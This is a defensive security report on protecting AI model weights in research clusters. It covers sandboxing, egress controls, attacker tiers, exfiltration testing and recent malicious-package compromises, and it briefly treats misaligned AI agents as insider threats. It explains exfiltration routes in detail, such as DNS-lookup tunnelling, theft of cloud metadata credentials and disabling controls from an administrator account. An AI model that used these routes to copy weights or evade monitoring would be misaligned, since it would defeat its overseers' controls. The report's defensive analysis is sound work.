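# Which attackers sandboxing and egress controls stop in AI research clusters

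## The cluster, the controls and the five kinds of attacker

An AI research cluster is a large group of networked computers on which a company's staff train, fine-tune and study AI models. The same machines often hold, or can reach, the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the company's most valuable models. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Sandboxing and egress control make such copying harder. Sandboxing runs a job inside a boundary that limits which files, devices and services it can reach. Egress control is any limit on data leaving the cluster, whether by destination, protocol, identity or volume. Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected environment.

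Both families of controls slow researchers down, and each works better against some attackers than others. A rule that stops a malicious software package may not stop the administrator who wrote the rule. Which controls are worth having depends on how the cluster is arranged and who is trying to get the weights out.

### The layout of a research cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones. It adapts a scheme NIST first made for scientific supercomputers. The computing zone contains the servers and their accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The storage zone holds datasets and models. Users and outside data enter through the access zone, which includes login services and data transfer nodes, machines that move large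 files between the cluster and outside storage. The management zone handles identity management, logging and monitoring. It also runs the job scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that decides which job runs on which machines.

In an example cluster of this kind, run by a single developer, one internal network joins the four zones. The storage zone holds the model's weights, in files that run to terabytes for a leading model, and accelerator memory holds another copy while a job uses them. Training produces more copies, because a long run saves its state at intervals so that it can restart after a hardware failure. Each saved state, or checkpoint, contains the weights at that moment. A checkpoint is therefore a portable copy of the model as well as a backup, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating checkpoint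 storage as a high-privilege system.

Some jobs have to read the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). The standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with security staff at the AI companies.

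Many other jobs run on the same cluster but don't need to read the large model's weights. In the example cluster, these include data cleaning, training runs on small models, and tests that question the large model and score its answers. These tests need the model's output, which a service elsewhere on the cluster can supply. RAND, a US non-profit research organization, observed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access to all of them.

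The nearby jobs are a concern because they share a network with the weights. Accelerators exchange enormous volumes of data during training, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that these accelerator networks lack the usual points for inspecting traffic. None of this traffic passes through a firewall at the edge of the cluster. A job that can reach the checkpoint store can copy from it without crossing the perimeter, so perimeter controls matter only when the copy has to leave the cluster.

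In an ordinary job, a researcher typically submits a script and the scheduler assigns it some GPUs. The machine pulls a container image, which bundles a program with its supporting software, then installs any other packages the script names, often from a public index. It may also download a dataset or an open model from a site such as Hugging Face. While the job runs, it writes checkpoints and results to internal storage and sends progress figures to a dashboard, which an outside vendor may host. Far more data comes in from the internet than needs to go out. But every download begins with an outbound request, which can carry data, so a job that is allowed to download files can also send data out of the cluster.

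### Isolation, from weakest to strongest

The weakest boundary is a set of process limits. The operating system gives the job its own account and restricts the files it can open, the memory it can use and the requests it can make of the kernel, the system's core. These limits stop a job from reading another user's files by accident or through a simple deliberate attempt.

A container adds a private view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The job inside can't access anything the operator left out of that view, such as weight files that nobody attached to the container. But all containers on a machine share one kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a job escape. A virtual machine gives the job its own kernel, with a thinner layer of software, the hypervisor, between it and the hardware. That blocks attacks that depend on a flaw in a shared kernel, but the hypervisor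 can have flaws too. Guo and Tomlinson warn that hostile code can break out of both containers and virtual machines and reach the underlying host or adjacent memory.

A dedicated host is a physical machine that runs only jobs of one trust level. It blocks attacks that need a neighbor on the same hardware. This matters on GPUs because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, if the system does not properly clear a GPU's memory, remnants of one job's data can be exposed to the next.

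The strongest isolation is a separate network for the machines that hold weights, so that code that escapes its sandbox elsewhere has no route to them. Thiergart and colleagues specify a strict version called the weight enclave. This is a small, separately isolated part of the network, within a single facility, that holds the systems needing direct access to weights and runs only code that staff have tested and signed.

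These boundaries do little against a job that is authorized to use the weights, because that job is already inside them. For such jobs, RAND recommends permitted interfaces, which are narrow software services that let staff use the weights without being able to read or copy them freely. For example, a researcher can request a fine-tuning run on a chosen dataset, and the service performs it without the researcher's own code opening the weight files. Two-party authorization places a similar control on people by requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, such as widening what the interface permits.

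### Egress controls

Without egress control, a job can connect to any address on the internet. Default-deny egress blocks all outbound connections except those to destinations on an allowlist, so hostile code cannot simply report to a server of its author's choosing. The allowlist cannot by itself distinguish a proper upload to a permitted site from an upload of stolen data to the same site.

A proxy is a server that makes outbound connections on a job's behalf. It can check the user, the protocol and sometimes the message's contents, so it can block requests that an address filter would allow. A package mirror is an internal server with approved copies of outside software, which gives jobs much less reason to connect to outside servers. It also blocks unapproved packages, including a newly published harmful version.

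A bandwidth cap limits how many bytes can leave per unit of time, whatever their destination. It blocks large transfers but lets small ones through. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of the enclave, so that it holds even if no one notices the attempt. They note that the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary.

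An air gap means that a network has no connection to outside networks. This blocks the ordinary network routes out, so an attacker has to use people, portable storage or stray signals from the equipment.

At least one large developer has reportedly adopted some of these controls. OpenAI introduced deny-by-default internet access for internal systems and air-gapped part of its infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times article based on unnamed people close to the company. This is thin evidence of how widely either measure applies to everyday research jobs.

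### Five starting positions

The five attacker tiers differ in what each attacker starts with. A malicious dependency starts with code running in a job. An outsider has planted harmful code in a package that a researcher installs, and that code can access whatever the job can. The outsider needs no account on the cluster and may not know which companies will install the package.

Careless staff have legitimate access and do not want anything stolen, but they put a password in a public code repository, or leave a checkpoint somewhere convenient and forget it. An opportunistic insider has the same access but bad intent, and takes what is easy to take without attacking the controls. A determined privileged insider plans a theft and has authority over the controls, either by administering the systems they depend on or by approving changes to them. In the example cluster, this is usually someone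 with rights in the management zone.

State operators start with years of funding and with zero-days, which are software flaws that have no patch because the people who could fix them do not know about them.

AI agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders, while Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct insider threat whose remedies largely overlap with those for states. An agent on the cluster starts with code running in a job and the permissions of its account. An agent that can only submit experiments has much less control over the cluster than one that can edit firewall rules.

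### Where the tiers fall on the OC and SL scales

Drawing on interviews with some thirty experts, RAND researchers sorted attackers by resources into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker grade of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacker grades when it extended the scheme from model weights to research secrets. The last column below places the five tiers on the scale according to those definitions, but RAND did not make these placements.

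| Grade and matching level | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Tiers that fall here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Crude malicious dependencies; strangers who find what careless staff exposed |
| OC2, SL2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Better-made malicious dependencies |
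| OC3, SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less | Up to $1 million; an insider has far less | Major infrastructure and no access; or an insider's access | Opportunistic insiders; determined privileged insiders; criminal groups' malicious dependencies |
| OC4, SL4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | State operators on routine business |
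| OC5, SL5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | State operators at full effort |

RAND offers weaker assurance at the higher levels. It defines SL1 as a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs, and SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 unattainable with the means then available. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it an option for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. The levels also appear to be developing from a way to measure security into formal standards. NIST (2026) put talks on a RAND SL3 standard and an SL5 overlay on the agenda of a July workshop.

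RAND's benchmarks introduce the controls at different security levels. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds permitted interfaces, dedicated devices for weights and approval by more than one person. SL4 isolates the weight storage and uses hardware to limit its output rate. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use.

RAND acknowledges that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Meeting SL2 therefore doesn't show whether a company could stop an employee who wants to take the weights.

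OC3 combines a crime syndicate that has ten professionals and a million dollars but no access with a single employee who has little money but already has access. RAND groups them because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets. This grouping is sensible for setting a budget but much less helpful for choosing egress controls. Default-deny egress is a real obstacle for a syndicate whose code has to contact an outside server, but a small one for an administrator who can edit the allowlist. OC3 also merges the two malicious insider tiers. Its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, who may have broad access to models but no control over the firewall. A company policy that promises protection from "insiders" can be ambiguous in the same way.

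Careless staff have no grade because they don't attack anything, but almost anyone may be able to exploit what they expose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, who rated exposed credentials and misconfigured systems as workable routes even for OC1. These ratings are informed judgments about a related problem, the theft of research secrets, and not a count of incidents.

### Why the tiers are not a ladder

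Each of RAND's grades includes, by definition, the capacities of all the grades below it. The five tiers instead describe where an attack begins, and a well-funded attacker can begin at any of those points. A cluster that can resist state operators therefore still has to guard against a malicious package.

A state can plant a malicious package in the software supply chain. The experts in the 2026 study rated this kind of compromise as highly feasible at every grade from OC1 to OC5, but they thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two lowest grades. A state can also recruit an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among their methods of attack, and their workshop participants ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. If the recruit runs the management zone, the cluster faces a determined privileged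 insider backed by a government's money and patience.

Real campaigns also chain methods. An attacker might get in through a planted package, go further with a stolen password, and save a zero-day for the one boundary that easier methods can't cross. Defending against the lower tiers therefore helps against states too, because it removes their easier options. Chaining means that a finding such as "a container stops malicious dependencies" holds for the usual author of such a package, but a state's package may carry an exploit that escapes the container. RAND warns that spending on defenses against hostile code does not close gaps in physical security or staff vetting.

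### Weights and small secrets

So far, this report has treated the model's weights as the target. They are very large, they can be kept on a few servers, and a thief needs nearly all of them. Someone who steals them can use the model at once, given enough computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts). RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to defend than the architecture, which is far smaller, is known to many more employees, and can be memorized by an engineer.

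Training methods and other research ideas share that problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable ones fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation. A stolen idea is not a finished model, and exploiting it takes computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who has these can use it to improve every later model. Because weights and ideas differ so much, the same researchers accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2.

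The difference affects how useful several controls are. A bandwidth cap tight enough to hold back terabytes will let a training recipe through without noticeable delay, and an air gap does not stop someone from remembering what was on a screen. A separate network still helps protect a secret that is kept only there, but ideas are rarely confined to one network.

Passwords and encryption keys are also small secrets. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, too small for any practical cap on outbound data to stop. But if the weights it unlocks are still inside the cluster, the thief has to move terabytes out, and the cap limits that transfer.

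## How to judge whether a control stops an attacker

Whether a control such as a bandwidth cap works depends on which part of the theft it has to prevent. One repeatable way to judge a control is to break the theft into steps, find the step it acts on, and check whether a particular attacker could get past the control.

### Four steps of a theft

To steal weights, an attacker has to run code on the cluster, reach the weights, move the data out, and finish before someone responds. Running code can mean planting a program or typing a copy command. Reaching the weights means being able to read them from the storage zone, accelerator memory or a forgotten checkpoint. The data usually leaves over the network, but a person can also carry a drive out of the building. If staff cut off the transfer at 5 percent, the attacker doesn't have a working model.

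Some attackers don't have to complete every step themselves. A researcher running a job that reads the weights has already completed the first two, and if a careless colleague copies a checkpoint to public storage, whoever finds it starts with the first three done.

| Control | Step it acts on | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Run code | Keeps unapproved packages out of jobs |
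| Container, virtual machine, dedicated host | Reach the weights | Keeps a job away from files and memory outside its boundary |
| Separate network, weight enclave | Reach the weights | Removes the route from other jobs to the weights |
| Permitted interface | Reach the weights | Lets staff use the weights without reading them |
| Default-deny egress, proxy, air gap | Move the data out | Closes most or all network exits |
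| Bandwidth cap | Finish before someone responds | Makes a large transfer take longer |
| Logging and monitoring | Finish before someone responds | Gives staff a reason to step in |
| Two-party authorization | Any step that the requested change would open | Puts a second person between the request and the change |

Sorting controls this way exposes gaps. For example, a company may have three products that inspect outgoing traffic but nothing that keeps an ordinary job from accessing the checkpoint store. Sorting also keeps people from overstating what a control does, which is a common mistake. Default-deny egress makes it harder for a malicious package to send anything out, but the package can still run and can read or delete whatever the job can access.

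### Three questions about each control

A control stops a given attacker if the attacker's route crosses the boundary it enforces and the attacker can't change the control, switch it off, or break the software it depends on.

An attacker's route can avoid a control in two ways. It may not cross the control's boundary at all, like a copy made over the internal network. Or it may pass through an opening that the control leaves on purpose, like an upload to a site on the allowlist. Such an upload crosses the firewall, but it still counts here as avoiding the control.

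Whether an attacker can switch off a control depends on permissions and on how the control behaves when it breaks. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog that many other standards build on, has several relevant entries. One puts security tools on subnetworks physically separate from the systems they monitor. Another sends all privileged network access through a dedicated interface, where the organization can restrict and record it. A third requires a boundary device to fail secure, meaning that a crash must not let information out, because otherwise an attacker could disable a firewall by crashing it.

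Every control relies on some software, so whether it stops an attacker depends partly on how much software that is and whether the attacker could find a flaw in it. A container relies on the host machine's entire kernel, while a hardware rate limiter relies on far less. A kernel with no publicly known flaws may be enough against someone who publishes an ordinary malicious package, but it is not enough against a state operator with a kernel zero-day.

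These questions closely follow an old idea in computer security, the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces NIST's requirement that the mechanism be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test fully. According to the same page, the requirement is in none of NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A company can therefore meet the high baseline without showing that its sandbox has these properties.

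### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts on a control, for a given attacker and route:

- Stops: the attacker cannot complete the step with the means that the tier normally has.
- Delays: the attacker can complete the step, but needs more time, money or skill.
- Only reveals: the attacker completes the step at no real extra cost, but leaves evidence that staff could act on.
- No effect: the attacker completes the step as if the control were absent.

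A control stops an attacker when the attacker's route crosses the boundary and the attacker can neither alter the control nor break what it depends on. If the route avoids the boundary, the control has no effect. It also has no effect if the attacker can switch it off, unless doing so leaves a record the attacker cannot erase, in which case the control only reveals the attack. If the attacker has to break software to get through, the control delays the attack.

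If a container in the example cluster has no weight files attached, a malicious package running inside it has to escape the container to read the weights. The package can't edit the container's settings, and its author probably has no working kernel exploit, so the verdict is "stops." For a state operator who has such an exploit, the verdict drops to "delays." An administrator can attach the weight files to the container, so the verdict is "only reveals" if a log elsewhere records the change and "no effect" if nothing does.

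A control often stops one route but misses another. The verdict should then reflect the route it misses, because the attacker can choose that route.

The scale condenses a longer one in NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide to building systems that keep working under attack. NIST's effects include precluding an attack, impeding it, limiting the damage and exposing the attacker. NIST considers an attack impeded if the attacker finishes late or has to use more resources to finish on time. This report uses "delays" for both. NIST cautions that its analysis cannot assess how strongly any of these effects would be felt by an advanced attacker, and that the effects depend on how people implement and use the control.

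Delay and detection are much more effective together than separately. For example, a cap on outbound bandwidth that stretches a transfer from an hour to two days is a strong defense if staff answer alarms within the hour, but it is nearly worthless if nobody reads the alarms until the following week.

### When layers fail together

Companies rarely rely on one control, and the usual argument for using several is that their failure rates multiply. Suppose a cluster has a container around each job, default-deny egress, and a monitoring system that cuts off suspicious transfers, and each layer stops nine attempts in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through all three.

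If one administrator account can disable all three layers, an attacker who controls that account gets through every time, however good each layer is.

The account matters even if attackers seldom obtain it. Suppose they hold it in ten of every thousand attempts. All ten succeed, and so does about one of the other 990, which makes eleven in a thousand, or eleven times the original estimate. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality under the same account would reduce the total only to about ten, while halving the attackers' chance of obtaining the account would reduce it to about six. In this example, the company would do better to protect the account or divide its powers than to buy another product.

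Layers can also fail together because they share software. If the container, the local firewall and the logging program all run on one kernel, a single kernel exploit may defeat all of them. Differences in attacker skill also make layers more likely to fail together. "Nine in ten" is an average over strong and weak attackers, and someone good enough to beat one layer is more likely than average to beat the next.

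Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, on links between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic. They also repeat NIST's warning that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

### Grading the evidence

The prediction from this reasoning may be wrong. Real incidents are the best check on it, because a real attacker chose the route and had something to gain. However, many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of published state thefts from research clusters is weak evidence that the clusters are safe. Thefts that a control prevented are also seldom reported, so public incidents are better evidence that a control failed than that it worked.

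An exfiltration test checks whether data can leave a cluster by particular routes. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker, choose their own route and usually try to stay hidden, so the exercise also tests whether staff notice and respond. Both show how a specific cluster performs, but only on the day of the test and only against what the testers tried. If a capable team spends two weeks attacking a cluster and fails, that is good evidence that criminals with similar skills would fail too, but weak evidence that the cluster would stop a state with a stock of zero-days.

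Expert estimates are the weakest grade. For some attacks, especially by states, they are nearly all there is.

### What an exfiltration test involves

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalog requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. The control covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. NIST's discussion lists prevention techniques, including disconnecting unneeded outside network interfaces, looking for unusual volumes or types of traffic, watching for programs that regularly contact an outside server, and checking for data hidden inside innocent-looking files. It does not specify how to run a test or what counts as a pass.

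The Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026) sets the frequency of testing at once a year or after any significant change. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 05-138 Issue 4* requires suppliers at the upper two of its four control levels to test their network boundaries at least every 12 months, through both authorized and covert channels. An authorized channel is one that the rules permit, such as an upload to an approved site. A covert channel carries data by a means not intended for it. For example, a job can spell out a file piece by piece in the website names it asks the network to look up.

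Québec's rule to test "after any significant change" is probably the more useful of these rules for a research cluster, because researchers keep asking for access to new destinations. With only an annual test, an allowlist entry added the day after the test would go untested for a year.

In the example cluster, a tester could create a dummy checkpoint of the same size and format as a real one, filled with random numbers, and try to get it out. The tester should try this with code inside an ordinary job, from a researcher's account, and from an administrator's account. For each route, the tester would record how many bytes left, how long they took, whether an alarm went off, and when someone acted on it. Those measurements mostly determine which of the four verdicts applies. If a full copy left in an hour and raised an alarm that staff answered the next morning, the verdict would be "only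 reveals."

Leaving out the administrator's account would make the results look better than they are, because the test would only measure how the controls perform when everyone who runs them is honest.

### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's 2024 study gives expert estimates of the feasibility of 38 weight-theft techniques, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It scores each technique from 1 (low) to 5 (high), separately for each attacker grade from OC1 to OC5.

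The scores came from interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops to debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had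 already done.

A score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed with a technique. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, with only the security mechanisms that are available everywhere, which is the main reason the scores don't measure how well a hardened cluster would resist attack. A technique that scores 5 would probably work on an ordinary company, but default-deny egress or a weight enclave could stop it. For techniques aimed at a particular defense, such as breaking into protected hardware, the experts assumed that the defense was in place.

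A technique such as stealing a password counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. A technique can therefore score high even when the attack would fail at another step. Within each grade, the score reflects the most capable actor, so an OC3 score may describe an insider and be far too high for a criminal group outside the company, or the reverse.

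Other features make the scores too low for some purposes. Each score describes one operation, but attackers can try again. A technique with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a thousand independent tries. RAND also expects capable states to have techniques that the experts had never heard of. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed especially about ready access to many zero-days and about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's stray emissions. The estimates are therefore least reliable for state operators, for whom incidents and tests also provide the least evidence.

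RAND used the scores mainly to sort countermeasures into security levels. A score above 1 was generally enough for RAND to include a countermeasure at the matching level. A company can similarly use the scores to decide which routes to test.

The 2026 follow-up on research secrets used a different method, so its numbers can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts for yes-or-no ratings, combined them and converted the result to a five-point scale. A high number may therefore mean that most of the experts thought an attack feasible, even if none thought it likely to succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also calculated "gap scores," which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defenses. These scores come closer to judging a protected system, although both measures are still opinions.

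## Malicious dependencies

A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run. A training script may import a dozen packages, and each brings in others, so a single job can run code from hundreds of authors the researcher has never heard of.

### How hostile code gets into a job

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. GitHub, which runs the JavaScript counterpart, npm, says that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones, often with names that resemble those of popular packages. An attack is more dangerous when the attacker inserts code into a popular package, usually after stealing its maintainers' publishing credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which code from one such package steals a developer's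 publishing credentials, which the attackers then use to take over the next package.

Malicious code in a package can run when a job installs the package, when a script imports it, or every time Python starts. In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, the malicious code ran only if a program imported the affected file. Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code. The attacker had added a file that Python reads automatically at startup.

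Attackers can also get in through build tools, which test and assemble software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced those two versions to Trivy, a security scanner that the project's build system ran. Model files can carry code too. Python's pickle format stores a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file runs those instructions. Formats such as safetensors remove that risk by storing only the numbers and some descriptive text, but a downloaded model may still come with its own Python code.

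In all these cases, the hostile code has the job's permissions, because the operating system grants access by account and does not distinguish the researcher's code from a package's.

Most attackers who write malicious dependencies don't target a specific victim. Their code collects data that is valuable almost anywhere, such as passwords, access tokens and cloud keys, and sends it to an outside server. This works on an ordinary laptop, which can usually connect to any address, but it works much less well on a cluster that restricts outbound connections.

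### The PyTorch nightly compromise

PyTorch is a software library that many AI researchers use to build and train models. Its developers publish a test version, the nightly build, every day. In December 2022 the nightly build depended on torchtriton, a package PyTorch hosted on its own index. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence. PyTorch (2022) warned that anyone who had used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 had received the attacker's version.

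On the example cluster, the attack would begin when a researcher submits a job that installs the nightly build. Pip fetches the hostile torchtriton along with the other packages. Its malicious program starts only when some code imports the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default. The program records the machine's name, username, working directory, name server addresses and environment variables, where researchers often keep access tokens. It then reads the machine's list of accounts, the user's Git settings, the folder of SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and the first 1,000 files in the home directory.

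The program could upload only files smaller than 99,999 bytes. It could not have stolen a large model's checkpoint, which is millions of times bigger, but an SSH key is small enough to upload, at a few thousand bytes at most.

The program sent the data out through Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which computers use to turn a site's name into a numeric address. Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. A program can therefore write a piece of stolen data into the first part of a name under the attacker's domain and look up that name, which delivers the data to the attacker's server whatever the reply. A name can have at most about 250 characters, which leaves room for perhaps 150 bytes of data. At that rate, a 3,000-byte key takes 20 lookups, while a terabyte of weights takes more than six billion.

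A default-deny egress rule would have blocked these DNS lookups if it covered DNS as well as web traffic, because the program sent them to an outside name server chosen by the attacker. Administrators sometimes leave DNS open because so much software depends on it. The rule would also have failed if a small change to the program had sent the lookups to the cluster's own name server, which would normally have forwarded them to the attacker's. The data would then have left the cluster without the job making an outbound connection.

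A filtered name server closes this second route by refusing to forward queries for any domain not on an approved list. It works only if the firewall also stops jobs from contacting outside name servers directly. Blocking only known bad domains is much weaker protection, since an attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars.

A package mirror that holds back new versions would have stopped the attack only if the delay was long enough. If a package was uploaded on December 25, a three-day delay would have let it in on December 28, two days before PyTorch's developers learned of the attack. A week's delay would have kept it out. The mirror would also have had to record which index each package should come from, because one that merged PyTorch's index with PyPI could have selected the malicious package from PyPI, as pip did.

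A sandbox without credentials would have left the program little to steal. In a container with no home directory mounted and no tokens in its environment, the program would have found the machine's name, the name servers' addresses and some system files. It could still have sent those out, but the attacker could not have used them to log in to anything. This is the best of the four protections against an unfamiliar package because defenders don't have to predict how the data will leave.

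### Later compromises

In December 2024 an attacker got four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used package for image recognition, onto PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had produced the first releases by tampering with a cache in the project's automated build system. For the later ones, the attacker used an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. The later releases lacked the signed record that the official build system created for each release it published, so a mirror that required this record would have rejected them but accepted the first releases. The payload was a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, reported that the packages were available for over 12 hours.

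The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated the theft and reuse of credentials. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to Decipher's *GitHub Aims to Improve npm Security After Malware Campaigns* (2025). A second version followed in November. Datadog Security Labs estimated that it took data from over 500 GitHub users in more than 150 organizations, and called this a lower bound. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that the worm hijacked 17 packages belonging to Postman, a maker of software development tools, for about six hours, and that separation between the company's environments kept customer data out of reach. Research jobs use little JavaScript, but many of the dashboards and coding tools around them are built with it.

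In 2026 attackers repeatedly compromised Python packages that AI developers use. Malicious versions of LiteLLM, one of these packages, appeared on March 24, and users downloaded them over 119,000 times. PyPI calculated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were set to install the latest version instead of a fixed one. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its developers had pinned its dependencies to exact versions.

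PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models with PyTorch, was compromised next. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) contains the maintainers' advisory of April 30. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran on import and downloaded a program it needed to run the credential stealer. Default-deny egress on a cluster would probably have blocked that download and prevented the theft.

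A larger wave of attacks, part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud, followed on May 11. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reported that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools, within six minutes. LiteLLM put the wave's total at over 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, one of which was the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) explains that the malicious version downloaded a second program from an outside address, and that this program searched for credentials in the background. Mistral traced the incident to a developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure.

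The same campaign also hit OpenAI. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. The company also replaced the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, because those repositories contained them. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached its intellectual property. The devices were in OpenAI's corporate environment, where a research cluster's egress rules would not normally apply. Any defense confined to the cluster therefore has a serious gap, because a key stolen from a researcher's laptop may let the thief log in to the cluster as that researcher.

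Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time on October 21. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker obtained a token with the project owner's permissions on October 10. The attacker used it to switch off restrictions on the release system, then started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The official system built and signed the release, so it would have passed a check of its origin. This time the attacker also compromised the container images. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that even the image labeled "latest" was malicious for a time.

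The October code also requested credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can get temporary keys for its own account. A job with no passwords in its files can still get a key this way, and because the request never crosses the cluster's perimeter, the sandbox itself has to block the address. Kubernetes creates a similar problem because it puts an access token in each container by default.

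In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The security company Aikido found that the code ran every time Python started and looked for keys to Microsoft's cloud (*Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*).

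### How long a new version should wait

These cases are the best evidence for a version delay, because the public indexes removed most of the malicious packages within hours. The November 2025 worm also hit PostHog, which makes analytics software. PostHog then adopted a delay and disabled install scripts, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. OpenAI was introducing a delay when the May attack came, and it says the two affected devices did not yet have the settings that would have prevented the download.

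| Package | Date | How long it was available | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | Up to five days | PyTorch |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Over 12 hours | Schulz and colleagues |
| Postman's npm packages | November 2025 | About 6 hours | Chehab |
| PostHog's npm packages | November 2025 | 5 hours 19 minutes | ilert |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
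| telnyx (communications software) | March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| Mistral's Python package | May 2026 | About 3 hours | Mistral AI |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes as a container image | Jensen and Wang |

LiteLLM gave a much shorter time for the March incident, about 40 minutes. Even one day would have been longer than either figure, so the difference doesn't affect which delay to choose.

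PyPI uses three days as its example of a delay, and both pip and uv, another installer, can enforce one. A three-day delay would have blocked every package in the table except torchtriton. A week would have blocked that too and seems a better default for a cluster that holds valuable weights, although researchers would wait longer for new releases. Security fixes need an exception, because the delay would otherwise leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

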